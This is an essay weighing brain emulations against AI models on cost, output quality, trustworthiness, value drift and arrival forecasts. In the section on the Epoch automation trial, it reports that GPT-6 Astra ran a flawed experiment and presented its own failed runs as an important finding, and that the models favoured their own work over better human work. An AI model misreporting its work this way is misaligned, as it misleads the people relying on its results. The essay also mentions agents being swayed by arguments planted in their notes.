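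Bits measure how unpredictable output is, not how good it is. A typist copying out a mathematical proof produces 10 bits a second, while the mathematician who spent a year finding the proof averaged almost none. The 10-bit limit therefore means that an emulation would produce far less output than machine-learning AI, but it doesn't show which would do better work.

### Starting each task with a rested copy

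In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes how an operator could avoid fatigue in emulations by saving one when it is rested and ready to work, starting a fresh copy for each task, and ending or retiring the copy when the task is done. He calls these short-lived copies "spurs". If each chip loaded its 80 gigabytes at 5 gigabytes a second, replacing one copy with another would take 16 seconds and cost about $180 in rent.

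An emulation that rests for sixteen hours a day costs $120,000 per working hour. Using rested copies would avoid this higher cost, but it wouldn't bring the price below $40,000 per hour, because that figure already assumes work in every rented hour.

Retiring the copies would be expensive. Hanson imagines retired copies running very slowly, but a slow emulation has as many synapses to store as a fast one. Storing one costs about $840,000 a year at cloud prices. An operator that retired one copy a day would add about $300 million to its annual storage bill every year, not counting chips, so it would have a strong financial reason to delete copies instead. Hanson expects emulations to regard deletion as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying, but an emulation that disagreed might refuse the work.

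#### The cost in lost learning

Each restart also erases whatever the previous copy learned. Suppose a copy works an eight-hour shift and spends *b* hours of it catching up on the project from notes. The cost per useful hour is then

$40,000 × 8 ÷ (8 − b)

Two hours of catching up raise the cost to about $53,000. Restarting stays cheaper than resting until *b* reaches about 5 hours 20 minutes.

A short-lived copy would need little catching up to fill in a tax form or perform a single surgical operation. On a project that lasts months, the notes would grow longer every day, and they would leave out much of what people learn by experience, such as which colleague's figures need checking. The operator could let one copy sleep and learn normally, then start each morning's short-lived copies from it. The new copies would begin with everything the long-running copy knew, but it would learn from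 their work only what they wrote down.

Restarting an emulation from the same rested copy every morning also removes one of the main advantages it might have over AI, which is remembering what it learned on earlier days. It has to rely on notes, as a language model does, but costs far more.

### Working with software and AI models

Emulations could make up for some of their limits with tools, as people do. They could keep notes to extend their working memory, do sums in a spreadsheet and ask an AI model to summarise long documents. An emulated lawyer wouldn't need to compete with AI at searching case law, because it could use AI to do the search.

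The emulation would then mostly be supervising, which involves waiting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Keeping the emulation running during that wait would cost about $27,000 in rent, so its operator would have to pause it and use the chips for something else. The emulation would still have to read the finished work at a human pace.

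### How good is the work?

Language models can read much faster than a human-speed emulation. Most people read about 240 words a minute, so an emulation would take about seven hours to read a 100,000-word file, at a cost of $280,000. A medium-sized AI model could process the same file in about a minute on a few H100s. One model also covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, whereas an emulation has only the knowledge of one person. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

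In 2026 it became much harder to argue, at least for short tasks, that evolved minds have a general ability to cope with the unfamiliar that training on data doesn't provide. People who expect emulations to stay useful often make this argument. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into an unfamiliar game without instructions and counts the actions the player needs to work out the rules and win. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

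MindStudio notes that OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on the same chart were tested under less favourable conditions. This weakens the comparison between models, though shipped products may well preserve reasoning in the same way. The test's organisers caution that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. Models have also improved quickly at longer games. Epoch AI reports that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

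#### Where people still do better

People keep a clearer lead on open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their research organisation and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and an employee who handed in the same work would have had to revise it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

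In one case, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment that gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the organisation's graphic style, while a staff designer drew a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work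 to better work by people.

If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in about a month. Other evidence also shows the human lead shrinking quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test began and 15.8% by mid-2026, before Fable 5.2 came out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many of those tasks.

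People's greatest advantage over AI is probably their ability to learn over months. A new designer picks up an organisation's style by having drafts sent back, and needs fewer corrections each month. An emulation could do the same if its plasticity worked properly and its operator let it keep its memories. But living designers learn just as well and are much cheaper, so this ability wouldn't give emulations an advantage over them.

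### Could enhancement lift the limits?

An operator could alter an emulation in ways that nobody can alter a living brain. For example, the operator could change the level of a simulated neuromodulator in only one region, then restore a saved copy of the emulation if the result was bad. Some changes might improve concentration or reduce the need for sleep, though any of them might also affect the emulation's values.

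Finding useful changes would be expensive. Testing one change for 100 subjective hours would cost $4 million in rent at real-time speed, so testing 1,000 would cost $4 billion, and most of the changes would probably do nothing or cause harm. The gains would also have to be enormous to close the cost gap with human workers. An emulation that did 10% more work per hour would cost 182 times a professional's wage for the same work, instead of 200 times, and one that did twice as much would still cost 100 times the wage.

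Expanding working memory or attention would require knowing what limits them, and nobody does. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for some scarce neural resource, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing account of what it is. Adding neurons might achieve nothing, because the brain doesn't seem to be short of them. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decision-making, and the human prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and decisions, has about as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies.

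#### A direct connection to the computer

An emulated brain would be software, so an operator could read or change any neuron without electrodes, in effect giving the emulation a perfect brain–computer interface. Zheng and Meister predict that even a very good interface would carry only about 10 bits a second of useful communication, because the brain forms its choices no faster than that. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get around the limit.

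Jiang expects more from interfaces, especially at first. Software could predict the next word, correct errors and spare the user some of the work of movement. But the user still has to choose which of the many words active in the brain to say, and that choice becomes the bottleneck as the interface improves.

Copying a skill from one emulation to another would also be difficult. A pianist's skill depends on a particular hand, its muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear and touch. Jiang argues that a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex would have to match all of this in the recipient. Giving both emulations the same virtual body would remove the differences between their hands, but not between their brains. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

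#### How much of the brain serves the body and senses?

If an emulation used most of its computing for seeing and moving, it might be able to do desk work without much of that computing. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles large volumes of sensory and motor signals, from an "inner" brain, which makes the choices. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the brain reduces this to the roughly 10 bits a second that affect what the person does.

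The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to a 2009 count by Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. It could account for roughly three-quarters of the arithmetic in an event-driven simulation, where neurons take up most of the arithmetic. But most of its neurons receive only about four inputs each, so it probably holds just a few percent of the brain's synapses. Since djbinder's central estimate depends on the memory needed for synapses, leaving out the cerebellum would hardly reduce the rent.

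The cerebral cortex has far more synapses. Its sensory and motor areas take up perhaps a third to a half of its surface, depending on where anatomists draw the boundaries. If an operator could remove half of all the synapses, the rent would fall from $40,000 to $20,000 an hour.

An emulation would probably think less well without the brain regions usually associated with movement and perception. Parts of the cerebellum work with the prefrontal cortex rather than with the areas that control movement. Memory champions remember long lists of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar place and leaving the items along the route, so even memorising numbers can use the circuits for vision and navigation.

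## Can emulations be made cheaper without losing what makes them trustworthy?

Emulations probably can't be made cheap enough to compete on price without losing what makes them trustworthy. The $40,000-an-hour estimate already includes the simplifications that change an emulation least. Simplifications that could save far more would also change how it learns, remembers or makes decisions, and anyone who trusted the original person would want the copy to do these things as that person did. The best reason for optimism is that a person's values may depend on much less of the brain than the rest of their behaviour does.

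### Why anyone would trust an emulation

The alignment advantage comes mainly from knowing whose brain was emulated. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* says that an emulation of the essay's author would still care about preventing global catastrophes and protecting the author's family and friends. The emulation's efforts would only partly satisfy the author's wish to be personally involved. The essay counts this as close alignment and suggests that it is essentially the only example anyone has.

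A faithful copy would also think things over the way the original does. Nobody can list in advance what an adviser should do in every situation, so people choose advisers partly for how they handle a new argument or admit a mistake.

Emulations would also be familiar. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, calls them "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a 2023 dialogue about a plan by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple to upload human brains before 2040. One participant makes the similar point that human minds usually go wrong in ways other people recognise.

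A faithful copy is only as trustworthy as the original, and many people with good reputations have abused power. Salamon used a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the point that emulations would share our values. People also earn their good records while living among colleagues, under laws, and in bodies that the police can arrest. Those records don't show how a person would behave as an emulation, which might have hundreds of copies, watch its operator delete some of them, and control systems that no human has ever controlled.

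Good candidates for scanning may also be scarce, because the scan destroys the brain. One commenter on the dialogue expects volunteers to be "deeply atypical" and some to be dangerous fanatics. Others reply that sane people have gone on missions with terrible odds, and that someone about to die of cancer would have little to lose. Dying volunteers seem the most promising group, although illness and medication may already have changed their brains.

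Testing an emulation thoroughly would also be expensive. A thousand one-hour tests would cost $40 million in rent, compared with about $53,000 for the same number of hours with an AI agent at OpenAI's rough rate. An operator could read every simulated neuron, just as a developer can read every number in an AI model, but that access doesn't explain either system's goals.

### Simplifications, from the safest to the riskiest

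The table ranks the main ways to save money by how much they change the emulation. The savings overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total.

| Simplification | Likely saving | What could be lost | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating synapses only when spikes arrive | 10 to 50 times less arithmetic | Almost nothing | Run both versions of a small circuit and compare their activity |
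| Using 16-bit numbers | Half the arithmetic time and a third of the memory | Very small changes in synaptic strength | Compare what the two versions have learned after several weeks |
| Deleting weak synapses | 2 to 10 times less memory | Faint memories, and connections that later learning would strengthen | Ask about old memories and measure how fast the emulation learns |
| Using simpler neurons | At least 80 times less arithmetic for the neurons, but hardly any memory | Computation within a neuron's branches | Stimulate or silence the same cells in both versions |
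| Switching off long-term plasticity | About half the memory | New memories and lasting changes of mind | Ask about a conversation from an hour ago |
| Removing brain regions | A few percent of the memory for the cerebellum, perhaps half for sensory and motor areas | Any thought or feeling that relies on those regions | Compare the emulation with patients who have damage in the same place |
| Distillation | Unknown, possibly hundreds of times | Anything the training did not cover | Put both versions in unfamiliar situations and run them for months |

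Event-driven updating is the safest way to make an emulation cheaper because the program solves the same equations. Its behavior would still diverge from the original program's because brains are chaotic. The fair test is whether the two programs differ more than two runs of the original program do when only the random noise changes.

Lower precision could stop an emulation from learning. 16-bit numbers near 1 are about 0.001 apart, so if a synapse with a strength of 1 should grow by 0.0003, the computer rounds the result back to 1. A thousand such events should make the synapse 30% stronger, but its stored strength never changes. A conversation lasting a few minutes wouldn't reveal the fault. Programmers can avoid it by keeping the learning variables at 32 bits, which uses more memory, or by rounding up or down at random so that the average comes out right.

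How much damage pruning does depends on how unequal the synapses are. If their strengths follow a log-normal distribution, the weakest fraction *p* of synapses holds this share of the total strength:

share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of synaptic strength. In 2005, Sen Song and colleagues found a σ close to 1 in the visual cortex of rats. With σ = 1, deleting the weakest half of the synapses removes 16% of the total strength, but deleting the weakest 90% removes 61%. Moderate pruning might therefore leave a neuron's behaviour roughly intact once the operator had adjusted the remaining synapses, but the most aggressive pruning would remove most of the neuron's input.

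The estimate of $40,000 an hour already assumes event-driven updating, 16-bit numbers and moderate pruning. An operator could go further by pruning more heavily, switching off long-term plasticity and removing the sensory and motor areas. If each step halved the memory needed, and simpler neuron models kept arithmetic from becoming the limit, the rent would fall to $5,000 an hour. That is still 25 times a professional's hourly wage of $200, or five times the wage per hour of work if the emulation ran at five times real time. The emulation would also be unable to retain new memories from one day to the next, and would have lost about three quarters of the connections left after the moderate pruning. Only distillation could plausibly save more.

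### How small a change can alter a person

Drugs can change a person's behaviour without changing the brain's wiring. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. Among those taking dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine, 17% had a problem such as compulsive gambling or buying, compared with 7% of the others. The patients weren't assigned to the drugs at random, but doctors often see the behaviour stop when they reduce the dose. An emulation whose dopamine receptors responded slightly too strongly might have similar problems, even with a perfect connectome.

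Moral judgement can also shift. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made healthy volunteers more likely to call it wrong to harm one person to save several. Benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, make it harder to form new memories, as does sleep loss. Sleep loss also affects judgement. In a 2007 study by William Killgore and colleagues, 26 adults who had been awake for 53 hours took longer than usual to decide emotionally charged moral dilemmas.

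The genetic evidence is weaker. One common variant of the COMT gene changes how quickly the front of the brain clears dopamine, and early studies linked it to differences in thinking. When researchers later pooled the studies, most of the effects on cognitive tests were close to zero. So not every molecular detail matters, and a small error in modeling one enzyme might do no harm.

People can also survive large brain injuries with much of their mind intact. Some children who lose half of their cerebral cortex to epilepsy surgery go on to talk and attend school. Henry Molaison (patient H.M.) lost most of both hippocampi in 1953. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but his intelligence and manner stayed much the same.

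These cases are less reassuring for emulation than they look. An injury leaves the surviving neurons following the right rules, and the patient has months to adapt. But a mistake in an emulation's update rules for one type of neuron would affect every neuron of that type at once. Some injuries also change values while leaving intelligence intact. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. The patients reasoned normally but were unusually willing to approve of personally harming someone to save others. An emulation could have the same fault and still do its job well, so competence tests wouldn't detect it.

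#### Fast reactions and slow thought

Participants in the davidad dialogue disagree about how much biology an upload could leave out. The usual argument for leaving out a lot is that people react too quickly for chemicals to do more than diffuse across the gap at a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on cell membranes, and therefore on the proteins in them. The participant who sets out this argument gives a 70% chance that measuring the membrane proteins would delay the plan, and a 30% chance that the brain's glial cells would.

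A commenter objects that this covers three-second reactions, while the thinking people care about often takes more than five minutes and may require synapses to change. Another adds that in *C. elegans*, some learning happens over hours in the protein chemistry inside single neurons.

Davidad says that an upload made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, much like the amnesiac patient H.M. Commenters discuss the example of an International Mathematical Olympiad winner scanned on the way into the exam. The frozen copy might still do well, because most of the learning happened beforehand. But a frozen copy of a great physicist couldn't spend months building new ideas on one another. In 2023 a commenter pointed out that language models could already do the quick thinking that is left, and the models have improved a great deal since.

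A frozen emulation could still be useful if people can solve hard problems by splitting them into short pieces and giving each piece to someone who knows nothing about the rest. Davidad thinks this way of splitting problems would be enough if it works, but he is very uncertain that it does. He says he no longer pursues uploading, partly because he doubts that even an upload with working plasticity would be enough to save the world.

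### Distilling an emulation

Distillation means training a smaller or cheaper model to imitate a larger one. An operator could run an emulation, record what it did and train an ordinary neural network to do the same. The network could use the parts of AI chips that a brain simulation leaves idle.

Student networks often match their teachers less closely than the term "distillation" suggests. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) trained image-recognition networks to imitate others, some of identical design. The students had the capacity to match their teachers perfectly but often made very different predictions. Some became more accurate than their teachers because they failed to copy them. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that student and teacher chose the same answer less than 100% of the time, however much data the student had.

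A student model that outperforms its teacher is useful for most purposes, but it is a warning sign when the goal is to copy a trusted person, because a student can evidently score well without working the way its teacher does. This evidence comes from image classifiers, though, and a student brain could learn from much richer data.

#### What the student would learn from

The operator could train the student on the emulation's behaviour or on its internal activity. Behaviour provides only 10 bits a second, so a year of it comes to about 40 megabytes and would cost $350 million in rent. Internal activity provides billions of times more information, because a brain whose neurons each fire once a second produces about 86 billion spikes a second. If the brain divides neatly into regions, the operator could train a separate network to replace each one and check it against the original's spikes.

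A model trained to imitate neural activity wouldn't necessarily produce that activity the way a brain does. Participants in the davidad dialogue discuss training a large AI model to predict neural activity instead of text. One says this is only a little better than imitating words, because the model could still behave wrongly in situations unlike those it was trained on. Another distinguishes human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave like people but work differently. This participant is fairly optimistic, guessing that the easiest way to imitate enough human behaviour is to work as a human does, and that researchers could check this by experiment.

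#### Why years are harder than seconds

A year of running an emulation provides about three million ten-second training examples, but only one example of how the person changes over a year. Collecting a thousand year-long examples would cost $350 billion, and running them all at once would take 20 million H100s, half the world's forecast supply for the end of 2026.

Small errors also build up. Suppose a student's opinion on some question, measured from 0 to 100, picks up an error of 0.1 points each day relative to the original's. If the errors go in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a difference of about 2 points after a year. If they all go in the same direction, the difference is about 36 points. No one-day test could reliably distinguish a student with random errors from one whose errors all go the same way.

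The student model also needs a way to update its beliefs, such as notes or further training. With either method, its beliefs would change as an AI model's do rather than as the person's would. A distilled emulation could therefore resemble the person convincingly at first but have a different character a year later.

### What imitations of real people have achieved

Researchers already build cheap imitations of real people, called "digital twins", by giving language models information about those people. These twins show how good an imitation can look on a short test, and where it fails. But they contain no brain data, so they can't show what distilling an emulation would achieve.

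Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts and survey answers to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version) and asked it to answer other questions as each person would. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person's answers are.

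| Method of answering 150 social survey questions | Matches the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with interview and surveys | 75.2% |
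| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People agree with themselves 79.5% of the time, and the combined simulation reaches 92% of that rate. Choosing the most common answer every time would reach 75% of it, or 59.3% agreement, without any information about the person. The simulation therefore covers about two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's agreement with themselves. That is impressive for a two-hour interview and some surveys, though a conventional statistical model trained on survey answers did equally well.

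The interviews and surveys did not help when real money was at stake. In economic games that measure generosity, trust and cooperation, the average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic details alone. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. This result is more worrying for trustworthiness than the survey scores.

Other studies show similar limits. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins based on more than 500 answers per person, from a dataset of about 2,000 people, predicted 71.7% of answers correctly but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models achieve a low average error on personality questionnaires by giving answers close to a typical person's. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that tests like that of Park and colleagues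 compare only recorded answers, and don't measure whether a close friend could spot the imitation or whether the resemblance lasts.

#### Imitating a change of mind

Digital twins do much worse when people's opinions change. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people. Each simulated person rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings and could then revise its own. The twins' first ratings correlated with those of the real participants at 0.31 at best, and their revisions matched only weakly. In 11 of the 12 models, the twins followed other people's opinions more closely than the real participants had.

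The models in that study were fairly small and had little information about each person. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, and built agents from the records of 498 South Koreans whom pollsters surveyed in 2017 about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. During three days of real discussion, support for resuming barely moved, from 59.3% to 59.2% of those who chose a side. Simulated discussion moved it by up to 18 percentage points, and with all six models, most agents ended up favoring a halt to construction.

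The agents were also easy to manipulate. When Jang and colleagues presented an opposing argument as something the agent itself had said earlier, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. These agents had only five facts about each person, so richer data might help. But an imitation that changes its position when someone edits its notes would be a poor choice for guarding anything important.

Some of the instability seems fixable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated people with real ones who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real people switched sides 8.1% of the time, while simulations by several existing methods on one Qwen model switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. The paper's new method lowered this to 7.4%. However, giving steady answers to repeated questions is much easier than changing in the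 right way after new experiences.

Long conversations can also change a model's views. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. No study has shown that a model can predict how one person's beliefs will change over many years. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem, and uses an American survey in which people answered questions six times between 1986 and 2019. The problem is hard partly because nobody can predict what will happen to someone over 33 years. A fair test of a distilled emulation would therefore give it and the original the same experiences.

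### Value drift through editing and selection

Even a perfect emulation might lose its values once its operator started improving it. Salamon says emulations could try to enhance their own minds, but warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". The operator would look for changes that raised output, which is easy to measure within days, but a loss of honesty or compassion might not show until the emulation faced a temptation.

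An example with invented numbers shows how selection can change values without anyone intending it. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 variants of an emulation and keeps the one with the highest output. If output follows a bell curve, the winner will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If output has a correlation of −0.3 with scruples, perhaps because scrupulous variants refuse some tasks, the winner will be about one standard deviation less scrupulous than average. Repeating the process could lower its scruples further. Even with no correlation, the emulation's values would still drift at random, because nothing would be selecting for the original ones.

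People who agreed to this kind of experiment might also be unusual. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so anyone who let an operator test 1,000 variants would have to accept that many of them might suffer. Cautious or compassionate people would be more likely to refuse, leaving the candidates least troubled by that risk.

Competition could have the same effect without any editing, since employers would prefer compliant copies. Salamon cites Bostrom's argument that values can disappear when people can engineer job skills separately from the human traits that usually accompany them.

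Saved copies provide some protection. An operator could run the original beside the edited version and discard changes that made the two disagree on moral questions. The operator could also restart the emulation regularly, before its values had time to drift. But Salamon points out that a "Big Brother" could use restarts to keep someone's goals the way he wanted them. Trusting a restarted emulation therefore means trusting both the emulated person and whoever controls the file.

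### Could values survive in a cheaper copy?

An operator who wants a cheap emulation has to change it in ways that weaken the reasons for trusting it. To restore that trust, the operator would have to compare the cheap version with the original over a long period. The main difficulty is knowing which situations to test, because the most important ones may never have happened before. The cost of the comparison is a smaller obstacle, since heavy use of the cheap version could spread it over many hours of operation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model's faithfulness as something to measure separately from whether it counts as an emulation, and say the field still has no standard way to measure it.

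The best argument against this dilemma is that preserving a person's values may take less detail than reproducing their behaviour. Most of the proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks, yet people often keep the same commitments for decades. They also remain recognisably themselves when they are tired or have forgotten most of their childhood. If a person's honesty depends on broad patterns across many neurons, an emulation could lose many faint memories and still be honest, which may be enough for a buyer who wants a careful overseer.

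The results from Park and colleagues give this some support, since a two-hour interview and some surveys captured much of what people think about politics, religion and family. But trustworthiness depends on what someone does when honesty is against their interests, and the same information did not help predict choices with money at stake. Evidence from the patients with prefrontal damage also suggests that some values depend heavily on particular circuits, which an operator would have to identify before deciding what to leave out.

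If preserving a person's values turns out to require little detail, that would help emulation's competitors too. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as a lossy representation of a person, but a lossy one might be good enough if it kept the person's values. A developer could then try to teach those values to an ordinary AI model from interviews and observed choices, without scanning anyone's brain.

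## Would cheaper AI arrive first and keep its lead?

Cheaper AI has, in effect, arrived first. AI models now do some professional work for less than a person would charge, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. AI will probably keep its lead, because the price of a given level of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year and the chips that emulations would run on improve by only about 50%. Advanced AI might eventually build emulations, but the laboratory work would probably still take a year or more.

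### When forecasters expect the first emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives dates from 2019 to 2087 for when hardware would be powerful enough to emulate a brain at the levels of detail most experts thought necessary. Someone would still have to scan a brain and work out the rules for updating its simulated state.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added those steps. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. For each of 100,000 scenarios, Sandberg's program drew:

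- a level of detail, centred on models that include ion channels and voltages
- a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for computing prices, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off
- a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin
- the time needed to develop scanning, centred on 10 years with a standard deviation of 10
- the time needed to turn scans into working models, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

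An emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computer prices. The dates below apply only to scenarios where an emulation eventually arrives.

| Result | Main version | Older price data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
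| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware is ready last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience is ready last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning is ready last | 8% | 17% |
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

Changing the price data moved the median by only five years but more than doubled the share of scenarios in which emulation never happens. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses. He also left out memory because he expected computers to have enough of it many years before they were fast enough. But djbinder estimates that computers will be fast enough before they have enough memory, so Sandberg's hardware dates may be too early.

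Schons forecasts an earlier date for the first human emulation, the late 2040s, though he allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. He doubts AI will speed up the work as much as people might hope, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require handling brain tissue.

AI is developing on a much shorter timescale than emulation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. djbinder thinks artificial general intelligence will probably arrive within five to ten years. Even the later end of that range is before 2040, when Sandberg's main model gives emulation a 2.4% chance of existing.

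### Why Hanson expected emulations first

Hanson based his case that emulations would come first partly on what AI researchers told him. He asked experts he met how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and most said less than 10% of the way. At 10% every 20 years, a field would need another 180 years to get there. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) concludes that this simple extrapolation puts human-level AI more than a century away, which would have left plenty of time for emulations.

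The forecast has badly underestimated AI progress. At its rate of 10% every 20 years, AI would have moved only about 6% closer to human level between 2014 and 2026. In that time, AI went from struggling with ordinary conversation to solving research-level mathematics and completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff give it.

Hanson's survey was small and informal, and the extrapolation assumed a steady rate of progress. But developers have increased the computing used to train leading language models fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Asking about subfields separately was also misleading, because one general model can now improve at translation, programming and mathematics together.

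A larger survey already gave reason for doubt. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's method to answers that researchers gave in 2016. Together, the answers implied human-level AI in 2056, eight years before Sandberg's median for emulation. Answers from researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 2162, the forecast that now looks worst. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating. AI Impacts gives conflicting figures for Hanson's own sample. One page reports that a single expert saw acceleration, and another reports that 44% of those who answered did.

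None of this makes emulation harder to achieve. It does remove the long period in which emulations would have had no serious competitor.

### How fast each is getting cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

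The price of a fixed score is a useful comparison for emulation because an emulation's ability would also be fixed, at the level of the person scanned. That price falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower average of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites an earlier estimate of 3.2-fold a year for one mathematics test.

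The cost of finished work is also falling more slowly than the cost of benchmark answers, because someone still has to check the work. If the agent in the earlier $110 example worked for free and nothing else changed, checking would still cost about $72 per hour of human-equivalent work. Another objection is that AI companies sell at a loss. GPT-5's full costs were about 1.8 times its revenue, but prices falling 13-fold a year drop by a factor of 1.8 in under three months.

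#### Chips and memory

Emulations would benefit from cheaper chips and better simulation methods, but not from better training. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance because newer chips are more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar has risen only 37-fold.

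That rate is probably too high for emulations. Epoch AI counts each chip's peak speed, which for recent AI chips comes mostly from tensor cores that a brain simulation can't use well.

Memory matters more, and it has improved more slowly. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of DRAM, the type of memory in computers and graphics cards, fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, but by only 12% to 15% a year from 2010 onwards.

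An emulation in djbinder's central case costs 200 times as much per hour as a professional. The time needed for a 200-fold saving is

years = ln 200 ÷ ln *r*

where *r* is the factor by which a dollar buys more each year. The table applies this to each trend.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly change | Years for a 200-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed AI score, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2 |
| A fixed AI score, *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 2.3 to 3.3 |
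| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% more | 13 (range 10 to 17) |
| DRAM, 1957–2018 | Price down 36% | 12 |
| DRAM, from 2010 | Price down 12–15% | 33 to 41 |

If better simulation methods halved an emulation's hardware requirements every two years, on top of the chip trend, a 200-fold saving would take about seven years instead of 13. The methods would have to save memory as well as arithmetic, though, and larger memory savings tend to change the person being emulated.

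The trend in memory prices has recently reversed. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Buyers were therefore paying roughly 4.5 times as much per unit. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that prices will rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter.

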